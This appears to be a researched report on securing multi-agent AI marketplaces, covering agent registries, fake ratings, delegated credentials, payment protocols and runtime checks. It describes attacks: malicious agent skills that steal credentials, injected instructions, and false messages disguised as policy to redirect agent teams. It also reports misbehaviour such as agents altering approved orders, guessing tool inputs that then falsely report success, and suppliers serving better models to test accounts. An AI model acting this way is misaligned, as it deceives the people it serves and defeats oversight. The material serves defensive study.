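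Joint tests require several suppliers to cooperate, including some that compete with one another. The operator can provide a shared environment with fake payments, where each supplier can connect a test copy of its agent without revealing its code. Testing every combination isn't practical, because fifty venue agents, fifty catering agents and fifty travel agents can form 125,000 different teams, and each update creates new ones. The operator could instead test each newcomer with a few widely used agents and a few that have caused trouble before. This would miss some faults that appear only in unusual teams.

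An agent can also pass many tests and still have a substantial failure rate. An agent that fails on 1% of jobs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent test jobs without a failure. If it then handled 10,000 jobs a month, it would fail on about 100 of them. This calculation assumes the test jobs resemble real ones, but real customers write vaguer requests than simulated customers do, and real hotels bargain harder.

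A supplier that hosts its own agent could also recognise the operator's test accounts and give them a better model than it gives customers. The operator can make this harder by occasionally sending test jobs through ordinary customer accounts. Any hotels and caterers involved in these tests would need to agree beforehand, because otherwise the tests would waste their time and might create real bookings.

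### Listing, updating and removing an agent

Once the catering agent passes, the registry has to record what the operator tested. Pautsch and colleagues designed AgentHub around a manifest that contains more than an Agent Card. The manifest specifies each capability's inputs and outputs, the other software the agent depends on, and the permissions it needs, such as access to files or the network. Software checks the manifest's format before publication. A supervisor could then automatically reject a catering agent that asks for passport data. The supplier only declares these permissions, so other software has to enforce them, as Android does for phone apps.

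AgentHub stores each manifest under a fingerprint of its contents, so a changed manifest becomes a new version. Test results belong to one version, so the catering firm can't carry the results for version 1 over to version 2. The results include the method, inputs and outputs, which lets others repeat the test. A separate log records the date and reason whenever a version becomes active, deprecated, retired or revoked, and nobody can edit past entries. By default, the registry stops returning revoked versions to buyers.

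Zhang and colleagues instead address how a customer can trust an agent from a registry the customer has never used. Their design has three layers. A root keeps the list of trusted registries, each registry checks and records its own agents, and resolvers copy those records and answer searches. An agent's identity combines its own name with its registry's name. For example, the firm at abc.com becomes abc.com.atiagent.cn in the registry atiagent.cn. If an attacker takes over a registry, the root can announce that the registry should no longer be trusted.

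The customer can choose among three levels of checking. The basic level verifies the agent's certificates and sets up an encrypted connection. The enhanced level also looks for the registration in the log, which would reveal a certificate that someone had secretly replaced. The advanced level adds a check that the domain's own records point to the same public key. A customer might use basic checking for a menu search and advanced checking before paying a deposit.

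| | AgentHub | The three-layer design |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Recording what an agent can do, with evidence for each version | Verifying an agent's identity across many registries |
| Removal | The registry revokes a version of an agent | Resolvers filter out revoked agents, and the root can revoke a whole registry |
| Tests so far | 24 searches among eight agents | 58 milliseconds per registration and 25 per search, on average |

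A single marketplace would probably benefit more from AgentHub's records, while customers who hire across several marketplaces also need something like the root. A drawback of the root is that whoever runs it could cut off every supplier in a registry. There is little evidence that either design is secure. Zhang and colleagues measured speed, and they acknowledge that a correctly registered agent can still misuse its tools. Pautsch and colleagues planned tests with impostors and malicious updates, but their published results cover only search.

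Updates are a weak point because a supplier can pass admission honestly and change the product afterwards. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported the security firm Zenity Labs' finding that attackers had copied skills and later added code to steal credentials. Scanning every new version addresses this when the store holds the files, but not when an agent runs on the supplier's own servers, where the model or instructions can change while the manifest stays the same. The operator can require suppliers to announce such changes and repeat a fixed set of tests at random times, though a small change could still go unnoticed.

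Deleting a malicious listing may achieve little unless the operator also bans the person or firm behind it. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found that attackers republished the same malicious skill under new names or accounts. Removing an honest but faulty agent can harm its customers. On npm, a large store of software packages, the removal of one trivial package disrupted thousands of projects. If the operator suspended the catering agent a week before the conference, the operator could block new jobs at once but let the agent hand its open orders to a person.

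### Ratings and false reviewers

A reputation system collects ratings from past customers and shows them to future ones. It can reveal faults that admission tests missed, and it gives suppliers a reason to keep performing well. But this works only if the ratings come from independent customers. A supplier can create many false identities, called Sybil identities, to praise its own agent or attack a rival's. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the attackers on ClawHub inflated ratings and download counts.

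The largest study so far concerns ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents' identities and ratings on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three chains from the standard's launch in early 2026 until 13 May, covering 173,473 agents and about 155,000 ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
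| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Suspect reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing suspect reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues treated reviewers as suspect if the first money in their accounts came from the same source. Shared funding suggests common control but doesn't prove it, because a company can fund accounts for many unrelated customers. But they also found large groups of linked reviewers giving many agents the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than separate customers giving their opinions.

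Changing an agent's score took very little feedback. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and the highest allowed rating is *V*, the number of top ratings needed to raise the average to a target *τ* is

*k* = *n*(*τ* − *m*)/(*V* − *τ*)

rounded up to a whole number. For example, if the catering agent has four ratings that average 85 out of 100, two perfect ratings raise its average to 90. Xiong and colleagues applied this to ratings on a scale of 0 to 100 and found that the median agent on each chain needed just one more top rating to reach 90. On Base, that would cost about a quarter of a cent.

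The actual standard is even easier to manipulate because it places almost no limit on the size of a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero. Using the median instead would prevent this, since an attacker would have to control about half of the ratings. But most agents have so few ratings that half can be just two or three.

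The ERC-8004 specification warns against averaging everyone's ratings and leaves users to choose which reviewers to count, but Xiong and colleagues found that the services needed to judge reviewers did not yet exist. The standard also provides for a Validation Registry, which would store independent checks of agents' work, but nobody had deployed one on the three chains. Buyers therefore had no independent test results to compare with strangers' ratings.

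It is unclear how much harm this caused. The median agent on Base had received only $0.70 in traceable payments, and Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether false ratings led anyone to lose money. The cost of a rating would matter more in a marketplace where a good score could win the organiser's $10,000 job.

An operator could accept ratings only from customers who have paid for a job. This would be a large change, because at least 98.7% of the ratings on each chain came with no proof of payment or link to a task. But a supplier could still open a second account, hire its own agent and pay itself, losing only the marketplace's fee. To prevent this, the operator would also need to verify customers' identities and limit how much any one customer can affect a score. Both measures reduce privacy, and the second gives a regular customer less influence than its experience may deserve.

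### Curated or open entry

In a curated marketplace, the operator reviews each agent before listing it, while an open marketplace admits almost anyone and removes agents that cause trouble. ClawHub's early months are strong evidence against admitting agents with almost no barrier to entry. Attackers needed only the time to prepare each malicious upload, so they could tolerate having most of them removed. Even a modest review makes this strategy less worthwhile because each attempt takes more time and effort.

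But curation doesn't guarantee safety. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's Alexa voice assistant, which found weak vetting and changes to the skills' supporting software after approval. A badge from such a store might even lead buyers to check less carefully. Google's four-step evaluation of featured agents is useful only to the extent that its tests resemble the buyer's job and apply to the agent's current version.

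Reviews also cost money, which is hardest on small suppliers. If admission cost $5,000, a supplier that expected 1,000 jobs would have to recover $5 from each, while one that expected 50 jobs would have to recover $100. The catering firm might decide not to apply, even if its agent were the best one for small conferences. An operator that sells its own agents has another reason to set high requirements or review rivals slowly. Published criteria, deadlines and appeals to somebody outside the company would limit this but add some cost.

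Open entry doesn't remove the advantage of established suppliers. A newcomer has no ratings, so buyers choose its competitors and it never earns any. Pautsch and colleagues warn that agents which recommend or install one another could strengthen this cycle and entrench mediocre products. They propose ranking agents by evidence of their abilities and giving popularity less weight. Test results would help a good newcomer only if it could afford the tests.

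A reasonable compromise is to make admission stricter as an agent's potential for harm rises. After an identity check and a scan, the catering firm could list an agent that only suggests menus. The agent would have to pass the joint tests before it could spend customers' money or handle their guests' medical information. The operator could pay for a first round of tests and send newcomers some small jobs, recovering the cost through fees on all suppliers. Pautsch and colleagues similarly suggest partial vetting for high-impact agents, and planned to compare curated and open registries under coordinated spam and emergency removals. For now, the case for this compromise rests mainly on experience with older software stores.

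## How authority and money are passed down the chain

A catering agent listed on the marketplace gets the right to spend the organiser's money only when the supervisor hires it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, describes delegation as handing over a task together with authority and responsibility for it. The organiser delegates to the supervisor, the supervisor delegates to the three hired agents, and any of those may delegate again.

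### Dividing authority without multiplying it

Under the rule of scope attenuation, each agent in the chain passes on no more authority than it holds, and only what the task needs. Current policy may reduce this further. If *H* is the set of things the delegator may do, *N* the set the task needs and *P* the set that policy allows at that moment, the new agent's authority *A* has to stay within all three:

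*A* ⊆ *H* ∩ *N* ∩ *P*

For example, the supervisor may read the guests' medical notes, and the catering agent could use them to plan the menu. But if the organiser's policy forbids sharing them with outside suppliers, the catering agent doesn't get them.

Money needs an extra rule, because several agents can draw on the same budget. If the venue, catering and travel agents each inherit the supervisor's $10,000 limit, none of them has more authority than the supervisor, but together they can spend $30,000. Separate limits of $6,000, $3,000 and $1,000 keep the total at $10,000. In general, if the supervisor has *B* left to spend, the limits *L*ᵢ it gives out must satisfy Σ *L*ᵢ ≤ *B*.

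Giving each agent a separate spending limit can leave money idle. If the agent booking the hall has a $6,000 limit and the hall costs $5,200, the catering agent can't use the remaining $800 until the supervisor moves it. A shared account avoids this, but then one faulty agent can spend everyone's money. The payment software also has to reserve money from the shared account before each purchase, or two agents could both see $3,000 remaining and both spend it.

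Tool permissions need similar detail. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has no built-in way to limit a caller to part of what a tool can do. A venue agent that only needs to see free dates in the organiser's calendar might also be able to delete events, unless other software prevents it.

### Why one check at the start is not enough

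A confused deputy is an agent that has the permissions an action requires but acts for a party that does not. Suppose the travel supplier's agent serves 200 customers and can read all their bookings. A customer with no right to see the conference speakers' itinerary asks the agent to send it to a new address. If the database checks only whether the agent may read the itinerary, it releases the file. To prevent this, the database has to check the requesting customer's authority, so the agent must present a credential from that customer.

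Authority can also change while an agent is working. Suppose an organisation cuts its procurement agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation, and the agent then reaches a price of $15,000. The agent's original permission covers the purchase, and the task may require it, but current policy does not allow the purchase.

Telling the agent about the new limit helps, but the agent could lose the message when it summarises its memory. It is safer to have ordinary software look up the current limit before each privileged action, such as signing a contract, making a payment or releasing private data. Checking only at payment would be too late if the agent had already signed a $15,000 contract, because the seller might hold the organisation to it.

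These checks slow each action slightly, and work stops if the policy service is unavailable. They also can't detect a bad decision within the agent's authority, so an agent with a $6,000 limit can still waste the full amount.

### What a delegated credential carries

A delegated credential is a signed record that an agent presents to show what it may do and for whom. The venue agent's credential would name the organiser as principal, identify the agent by its public key, and state the purpose, the $6,000 limit and an expiry date. A thief who copies the credential can't use it without the matching private key.

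*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes three linked tokens based on an existing website login standard. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third, which the user signs, authorises the agent to act. A hotel could check all three before accepting a booking. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) has a similar scheme that separates ownership from delegation. Ownership links the agent to the person responsible for it, while delegation gives the agent permission for a set period.

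Software can easily check a price limit or an expiry date. A purpose such as "arrange a suitable hall" is harder to enforce because someone has to judge what is suitable. A list of permitted actions, such as requesting quotes and booking one hall, is easier to check but may block a sensible action that nobody anticipated.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest basing credentials on macaroons, an existing type of token to which any holder can add restrictions. The issuer uses a secret key to create the first signature, *s*₀. Each new restriction *c*ᵢ then produces a new signature:

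*s*ᵢ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ)

HMAC is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The supervisor adds "at most $6,000" and gives the venue agent only the new signature. The venue agent can add "at most $500" for an agent it hires, but it can't recover the earlier signature and restore the $10,000 limit. An agent therefore can't widen its authority, but it can give the same $6,000 token to three others, so the payment software still has to keep a running total.

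### Stopping agents that are already at work

A credential stops working when it expires, but the organiser may need to revoke it earlier. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* suggests that the token include the address of a revocation service, where a hotel or bank can check whether the token is still valid. If the bank checks only once an hour, the agent may be able to keep spending for up to an hour after revocation. Credentials that last ten minutes shorten the delay, but each agent must renew its credential 144 times a day, and a failure at the issuing service interrupts legitimate work.

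For a revocation to affect agents further down the chain, each credential has to identify the one it came from. When the venue agent tries to pay, the bank can then check both its credential and the supervisor's, and refuse if the organiser has revoked either. If the venue supplier hired another agent with the supplier's own money and credentials, the organiser can cut off that agent's access to the conference budget, but only the supplier can stop it from running.

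Stopping a supervisor must also stop the agents it started. Otherwise they may continue on their suppliers' servers, with nobody reading their reports. Tomašev and colleagues call for protocols that revoke credentials and freeze contracts throughout a chain, but they do not give a detailed shutdown procedure. For the conference, a sensible order would be:

1. Block the supervisor from hiring agents or making payments.
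2. Revoke its credential and every credential that came from it.
3. Cancel each open task, using a list stored outside the supervisor.
4. Ask each agent to confirm that it has stopped and to list what it has already booked.

The supervisor is stopped first because it might otherwise treat a stopped venue agent as a failure and hire a replacement. The list of hired agents has to be stored outside the supervisor so that it is still available if the supervisor crashes. As a backup, each hired agent's permission could expire unless the organiser's system renewed it every few minutes.

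Stopping the work suddenly can leave the organiser with a hall and no food. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents save partial work in a standard format so that others can take over. Revoking an agent's authority or saving its work does not recover a non-refundable deposit, but a cancellation period before payment could prevent the loss.

### A payment under AP2

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, is taking over the work of standardising it. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines signed authorisations called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and a payment mandate covers how it pays. An open mandate of either kind sets conditions for a future purchase, while a closed one authorises one particular purchase.

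If the organiser is present, it approves the closed mandates directly. If the agent has to buy while the organiser is away, the payment works like this:

1. The agent drafts open mandates with conditions such as permitted sellers and a maximum price.
2. A trusted approval screen, which may not rely on a language model, shows them to the organiser and signs them after the organiser agrees. The mandates include the agent's public key, which ties them to that agent.
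3. The agent chooses an order, and the seller signs the items and price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that order. Both contain a fingerprint of the seller's signed order, so a later change to the price would no longer match.
5. The credential provider, which supplies the payment details, checks the payment mandates against the organiser's conditions and issues a payment token.
6. The seller checks the checkout mandates, its payment processor checks the token, and both return signed receipts.

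| Mandate | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | The user approved these conditions for the order | Whether the conditions match what the user really wanted |
| Closed checkout | The user or authorised agent accepted this order from this seller | Whether the order is a good choice and the seller will deliver |
| Open payment | The user approved these conditions for paying | Whether other mandates draw on the same budget |
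| Closed payment | The user or authorised agent approved this amount for this order | Whether the user can get the money back |

The strength of the proof of approval depends on whose key signs it. AP2 allows the company that provides the agent to sign for the user, and the seller then has to trust that company's account of what the user approved.

Useful conditions can also be hard to write for the conference. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes matching permitted items by their identifiers, which works better for shoes with a product number than for a hall the venue agent hasn't found yet. A seller that is unsure whether an order meets the conditions can require the user to return and approve it.

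The documentation gives the maximum for one payment in cents, so $6,000 becomes 600000, but its example of a total budget, 1000.00, appears to be in dollars. A developer who used cents for both could set the budget a hundred times too high. The total budget also applies only to payments under one open mandate, so spending by three agents under three separate mandates wouldn't be added together.

AP2 normally forbids an agent from trying another purchase under the same open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the first. But the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the credential provider would be wise to keep its own record of which mandates agents have used.

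The current version does not cover how one shopping agent delegates a mandate to another. The conference supervisor therefore has no standard way to pass part of its mandate to the venue agent. The organiser could sign separate mandates for the three hired agents, with limits of $6,000, $3,000 and $1,000, or let them collect quotes while only the supervisor pays. Having only the supervisor pay keeps payments in one place, but a confused supervisor can then misuse the whole budget.

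### Limiting losses to false identities

AP2 can prove that the organiser authorised a payment to a particular seller, but not that the seller is honest. Ratings may not help much, since a seller can easily inflate them using fake (Sybil) identities. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a payment system for open marketplaces that limits how much money such identities can put at risk, without trying to detect them.

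AgentValve represents the market as a network in which each link has a capacity, which is how much money one agent trusts another with. A buyer can pay a seller only if one or more paths between them have enough unused capacity. The payment goes directly to the seller, and the system reserves that amount of capacity on every link in the path.

The buyer's feedback then determines what happens to the reserved capacity. Positive feedback releases it and adds a direct link from buyer to seller, with capacity equal to the payment. Neutral feedback releases it without adding a link. Negative feedback removes it permanently, which makes another payment by the same route harder.

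Every path from an honest buyer to a dishonest seller has to cross at least one link from the honest part of the network to the dishonest part. At any time *t*, the money at risk, *F*, is therefore no greater than the total capacity of those links:

*F*(*t*) ≤ Σ *c*ₜ(*u*, *v*)

where *u* is honest, *v* is dishonest and *c*ₜ is the capacity from one to the other. If two honest agents extend $10 each to a fraudster's group, at most $20 is at risk, whether the group has four identities or 10,000. The fraudster can create unlimited trust within the group, but that doesn't add capacity from outside.

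A new seller gets its first capacity from a trust root, an agent that the system assumes is honest. The seller pays a non-refundable fee equal to the capacity it receives, so a fraudster pays $500 for $500 of initial trust, even when dividing it among many names. The guarantee also assumes that the blockchain recording the payments is secure and that honest buyers give feedback on time.

Zhang and colleagues tested the design on artificial networks and on one built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. With up to 10,000 false identities, the money at risk under AgentValve stayed at the fixed limit. Under two policies based on overall ratings, it grew in proportion to the number of false identities. The proof already guarantees AgentValve's result when outside capacity is fixed, so the test mainly confirms that the software follows the design.

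AgentValve's main drawback is that it can refuse honest payments. Of 100 requests on the Ethereum network, 44 failed because no route had enough capacity. Even with the loosest route limits tested, AgentValve accepted only 50. Those payments were worth at most about $12 each at the paper's exchange rate, so a new marketplace might struggle to support a $6,000 hall booking. In an artificial network of 8,192 agents with many more links, the same route limits allowed every payment.

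A simple payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21 in blockchain fees. At the same prices, a payment split over eight separate eight-link paths would cost about $0.67 to $3.36 in fees.

The guarantee limits the money at risk at any one moment, but not the total a fraudster can steal over time. Suppose a seller with $100 of capacity cheats a buyer out of $100, and the buyer doesn't notice before the feedback deadline. AgentValve treats the missing feedback as neutral and restores the capacity. If this happened ten times, buyers would lose $1,000, although no more than $100 was at risk at once. A seller can also earn more capacity through honest sales and then cheat on a larger one.

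This is a serious problem for the conference because the organiser may pay a deposit months before seeing the hall. A longer feedback deadline would help, but it would keep capacity unavailable to other buyers for longer. Malicious buyers can tie up capacity in this way, or destroy it with false complaints. AgentValve limits the capacity they can destroy to (*H* − 1) times what they have paid honest sellers, where *H* is the maximum number of links in a path. If *H* is ten, buyers who have paid honest sellers $100 could destroy up to $900 of capacity.

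### What *Intelligent AI Delegation* adds to access control

Access control decides which actions an agent may take. Several parts of *Intelligent AI Delegation*, including narrow permissions, expiry and revocation, are ordinary access control. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) traces tokens that carry their own permissions back to work by Dennis and Van Horn, and describes a system for health records that already limits how many times one party can pass access to another. But it adds that general delegation standards don't fully meet the needs of AI agents, which are less predictable than ordinary scripts.

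The proposal's additions are easier to judge by applying both approaches to the same problems.

| Problem in the conference job | Ordinary access control | What the proposal adds |
|---|---|---|
| The venue agent tries to spend $8,000 with a $6,000 limit | Blocks the payment | Nothing essential |
| The venue agent wants to hire an unknown pricing agent | Can block it if the rules cover hiring | A separate permission to delegate, with an outside check if needed |
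| The venue agent books a hall that bars outside caterers | Allows the booking if it is within the limit | An agreed test of the result before work begins |
| The catering agent's reputation collapses during the job | Leaves access in place until someone or some rule revokes it | Automatic revocation throughout the chain |

The agreed test is probably the most useful addition. Under what Tomašev and colleagues call contract-first decomposition, a supervisor delegates a task only if someone can verify the result, and otherwise splits it into smaller tasks. The venue agent's contract could require written confirmation that the hall accepts outside caterers. This would prevent the clash only if somebody thought to include that requirement. Some goals, such as a menu the guests will enjoy, are also hard to split into parts that software can check.

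Payment could then depend on passing the test. Tomašev and colleagues note that AP2 has no way to verify the quality of work, hold money until the work is done or reclaim it afterwards. They propose adding escrow, in which a third party or automated contract holds the payment until the buyer or an independent checker accepts the result. A hotel that normally requires a deposit might refuse these terms.

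Automatic revocation is riskier. If it relied on ratings that cost almost nothing to submit, like those in ERC-8004, a rival could use false reviews to shut down an honest caterer during a job. Tomašev and colleagues list reputation sabotage as a threat. Pausing new payments while someone investigates would do less damage than immediately cancelling every permission.

The proposal also limits long chains with "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept liability for everything the agents below it do or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. An agent has no money of its own to cover a loss, so accepting liability would mean little unless its supplier or an insurer agreed to pay.

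Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear how often their additions would prevent losses or how much the additions would slow work. They expect the overhead to outweigh the benefit for short, simple tasks. For a $20 coffee order, a spending limit is probably enough. For the hall, the organiser could adopt two of the simpler measures without waiting for a new protocol, by forbidding the venue agent to hire others and requiring written confirmation of the catering rules before it pays.

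## Checking handoffs and actions while the system runs

Requiring written confirmation of the hall's catering rules helps only if something checks for the confirmation before the payment is made. Suppose the venue agent has found a hall and proposes to pay $5,200 for two days in May, which is within the agent's $6,000 limit. It sends the proposal to software run by the organiser, which decides whether the payment goes ahead.

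### One booking, seven checks

The software can start with the cheapest checks and stop as soon as one fails.

| Check | An error it would stop | An error that could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Format: are the required fields filled in? | The field for outside caterers is blank | The field contains "yes", but the agent guessed |
| Range: are the values plausible? | A capacity of 4 people | A hall for 60 people in the wrong city |
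| Source: where did each value come from? | A price that appears in none of the hotel's quotes | A mistake in the hotel's own quote |
| Policy: does the organiser allow this now? | A price above $6,000 | A poor choice of hall at $5,900 |
| Goal: does it match the original request? | A one-day booking for a two-day conference | A need the organiser never mentioned |
| Execution: is this the order that passed? | A price that changed after approval | A payment made without going through the software |
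| Confirmation: did it happen? | A booking form that failed | A hotel that cancels a week later |

Ordinary code can do the format and range checks in a few lines. The source check needs data tagged with its origin, and the policy check has to look up the current limits. The goal check is harder to automate. Software can compare dates and guest numbers with the organiser's original request, but a language model or a person has to judge whether the hall is suitable, and either could be wrong.

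An approved order also has to stay the same until the software sends it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) warns that an agent can rewrite details after the check but before the action. If the venue agent raised the price to $5,900 after approval, the payment would still be within its limit. The software can prevent this by sending exactly the order it checked.

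A hotel may make a booking but its confirmation may be lost. If the agent then tries again, it will book twice. Wang and colleagues cite UndoBench, a test in which simple retries after a lost reply duplicated the outside effect in 53% of trials. The usual remedy is to give each order a unique number so that the seller's system can recognise a repeat. In LIMBO, another benchmark they cite, this cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. Software outside the model should create and store the number, because a language model may word its second request differently, and a number calculated from the wording would then fail to match.

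### Handoffs with named fields

A structured handoff passes information in a fixed format with named fields that software can check. Reid and colleagues show its value by changing their example of the contractor's trip to Sydney, where the booking agent guessed the missing details and bought the wrong ticket. In the new version, the chatbot must fill in a form with fields for the departure airport, destination, date and cabin class. It has the same information as before, so two fields are left empty. The booking agent can now see what is missing, so it stops and asks the chatbot to get the answers from the contractor.

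An agent can still fill an empty field with a guess. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, some agents gave tools placeholder text, such as the file path "path_to_local_copy", and the tools reported success. A form is less likely to encourage guessing if it allows "unknown" and has a field for the source of each value.

Someone also has to choose the fields in advance. If the venue form has no field for catering rules, the venue agent may leave out a restriction it would have mentioned in a free-text message. A field for other conditions would help, though software can't check its contents as easily.

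Even a complete form can mislead when two organisations use it. Reid and colleagues point out that a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can have different operational meanings on each side. For example, the hotel's agent might return "confirmed" for a hold that lapses after 48 hours unless a deposit arrives. The supervisor might take "confirmed" to mean a final booking and move on to catering. Each agent would have used the field correctly by its own organisation's definition, and the format check would pass.

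To prevent this, Reid and colleagues suggest that the marketplace's agreement define important terms for everybody, and that both agents issue a structured statement of the terms of the deal before either commits. If the hotel's statement read "held until 14 March, $1,000 deposit required", the organiser's software could detect that it differed from "booked". The marketplace can enforce one message format for all participants, but its definitions will cover only the terms that somebody expected to cause trouble.

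### Rules in a prompt and rules in software

The organiser could write "never pay for a hall until it confirms that outside caterers are allowed" in the venue agent's instructions. The model would probably follow this rule most of the time, but as with any other text the model reads, a summary can omit it or an injected instruction can override it.

If the payment software enforces the rule, it refuses the payment until the hotel has supplied the confirmation, whatever text the model produces. This is stronger than relying on the model to follow its instructions, but it fails if the agent can pay another way, such as by entering a saved card number on the hotel's website.

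Some rules are also hard to express in code. Software can block a payment above $6,000, but it can't easily decide whether an agent has negotiated fairly. Instructions are still useful for such rules. Instructions also save time when software enforces a rule, because an agent that has read the spending limit should propose fewer payments that the software will refuse.

Commercial platforms now sell guardrails that act at several points in an agent's work. Microsoft's *The Governance Layer Every Enterprise AI Agent Needs* describes guardrails that inspect the user's request, the agent's proposed tool call, the information the tool returns and the final answer. If an employee asks an HR agent for a colleague's salary, the guardrails could block the request, the query to the HR system or the release of the figure. A guardrail that has to recognise an unsafe request can miss one, so it is less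 dependable than a fixed spending limit, but checking at four points gives the system more chances to catch what the first check missed.

### A layer above every vendor or controls inside one platform

A company that uses agents from several vendors has to decide where these rules should run. The trade publication Verdict describes two approaches. IBM, Salesforce and ServiceNow offer control planes, which are software layers that apply policies to agents from different vendors. Microsoft and Oracle mostly build governance into their own platforms, though Microsoft's tools also extend to agents built by its partners.

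A layer above all the vendors gives a company one list of its agents and one place to change a rule. Charlotte Dunlap, a GlobalData analyst quoted in Verdict, says this addresses a real problem because most organisations can't see which agents they have or what those agents are authorised to do. But the layer can block only activity that passes through it, which may exclude what a hired agent does on its supplier's servers.

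A platform that runs an agent can inspect each tool call before it happens and cut off a tool immediately. It usually can't do this for agents on another company's platform, so a firm with agents on three platforms may have to write the same spending rule three times and keep the copies consistent.

For the conference, the organiser would probably need its own layer to check every handoff and payment, because the three suppliers may use three different platforms. Each supplier could add finer checks inside its own system. The organiser's layer should also control the payment credentials, so that agents can't avoid its rules by paying directly.

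### What *From Spark to Fire* tested

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, provide one of the fuller tests of checking messages between agents. They first model how a false claim spreads. For each agent *i*, *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that it has adopted the claim by round *t*. In the next round, this becomes

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + [1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)] × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − *βs*ⱼ(*t*))]

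The product covers every agent *j* whose output agent *i* reads. The number *β* is the chance that reading one affected agent's output leads agent *i* to adopt the claim, and *δ* is the chance that an affected agent drops it.

Suppose the conference team has a supervisor and three hired agents, and the supervisor's plan contains the wrong date. Xie and colleagues estimated *β* at 0.42 for an undefended team with a central supervisor, so each hired agent has a 42% chance of adopting the date in the first round. If all three adopt it and a corrected supervisor then reads their reports, the supervisor has a 1 − 0.58³, or about 80%, chance of adopting the date again. Repetition makes the error harder to remove, although the formula treats the three reports as independent influences, which is doubtful when they all came from one plan.

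Xie and colleagues also derive a warning test. An error tends to grow at first if *βρ*(*A*) > *δ*, where *ρ*(*A*) is the spectral radius of the network, a measure of how strongly its connections feed back on themselves. The radius is about 1.73 for a supervisor exchanging messages with three agents, and 3 for four agents that all read one another. With *β* at 0.42, *βρ*(*A*) is about 0.73 for the supervised team, well above the estimated *δ* of 0.08. But in a one-way chain nothing feeds back, so *ρ*(*A*) is zero and the test never predicts growth, even though an error can travel the whole length of the chain. Xie and colleagues call the test a heuristic and advise against treating it as a calibrated prediction of risk.

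They then ran experiments on six widely used frameworks for building teams of agents. LangChain and MetaGPT arrange agents in a chain, CrewAI and LangGraph put a supervisor in the centre, and AutoGen and CAMEL let all the agents read a shared conversation. In the first experiment, the researchers planted an outdated notice about a data source in one agent's instructions. Every agent eventually used it in five of the frameworks, and 89% did in LangChain. Several teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

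When the researchers planted the error in the supervisor, it reached the whole team in both supervised frameworks. When they planted it in a worker, it affected an average of 16% of agents in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph. This fits the difference Yu and colleagues found between errors that all agents receive and errors that only one receives.

In a second experiment, an attacker inserted one false message while the teams analysed data, solved maths problems or looked up answers to science questions. A false claim on its own rarely reached the final result, although it did in 47% of MetaGPT's maths runs. The same claim succeeded far more often when the attacker presented it as company policy or an urgent security fix. These disguised versions succeeded in 32% to 52% of runs in CrewAI and 77% to 100% in the other frameworks, depending on the framework and the task.

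### How the defence works and what it costs

The defence in *From Spark to Fire* is a software layer that intercepts each message before the next agent reads it. It needs no change to the agents or the connections between them. A language model splits the message into single claims, and a smaller model compares each claim with a record of claims the system has already confirmed.

The software passes a claim that follows from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the software blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. Claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts are uncertain, and how the software handles them depends on the mode. Speed mode passes them on with a warning tag, Balanced mode verifies those from influential agents, such as a supervisor, and Strict mode verifies them all. To keep a disputed claim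 from holding up the job indefinitely, the software limits the number of rewrites, then drops any claim that still contradicts the record.

Xie and colleagues tested the three modes on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph. They compared them with agents that reviewed their own messages, a guardrail called AGrail that accepts or rejects whole messages, and a control-flow guard that restricts which agent may act next. The table shows averages across the three frameworks and the three forms of the attack. The cost of running a model depends largely on the number of tokens.

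| Defence | Final result free of the false claim | Result free of the claim and usable | Tokens per usable, clean result | Seconds per usable, clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Speed mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
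| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

The averages include the bare false claim, which rarely worked even against undefended teams. For the two disguised attacks alone, an average of 86% of results were clean in Speed mode, 93% in Strict mode and 6% when agents reviewed their own messages. In LangGraph, however, Speed mode kept only 58% of results clean when the attacker presented the claim as company policy.

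Strict mode used almost three times as many tokens as Speed mode to raise the share of clean results by five percentage points. That might be worthwhile for a $5,200 payment but probably not for a menu suggestion. A team with no defence took about 41 seconds and 7,365 tokens per run, so even Speed mode added considerable overhead.

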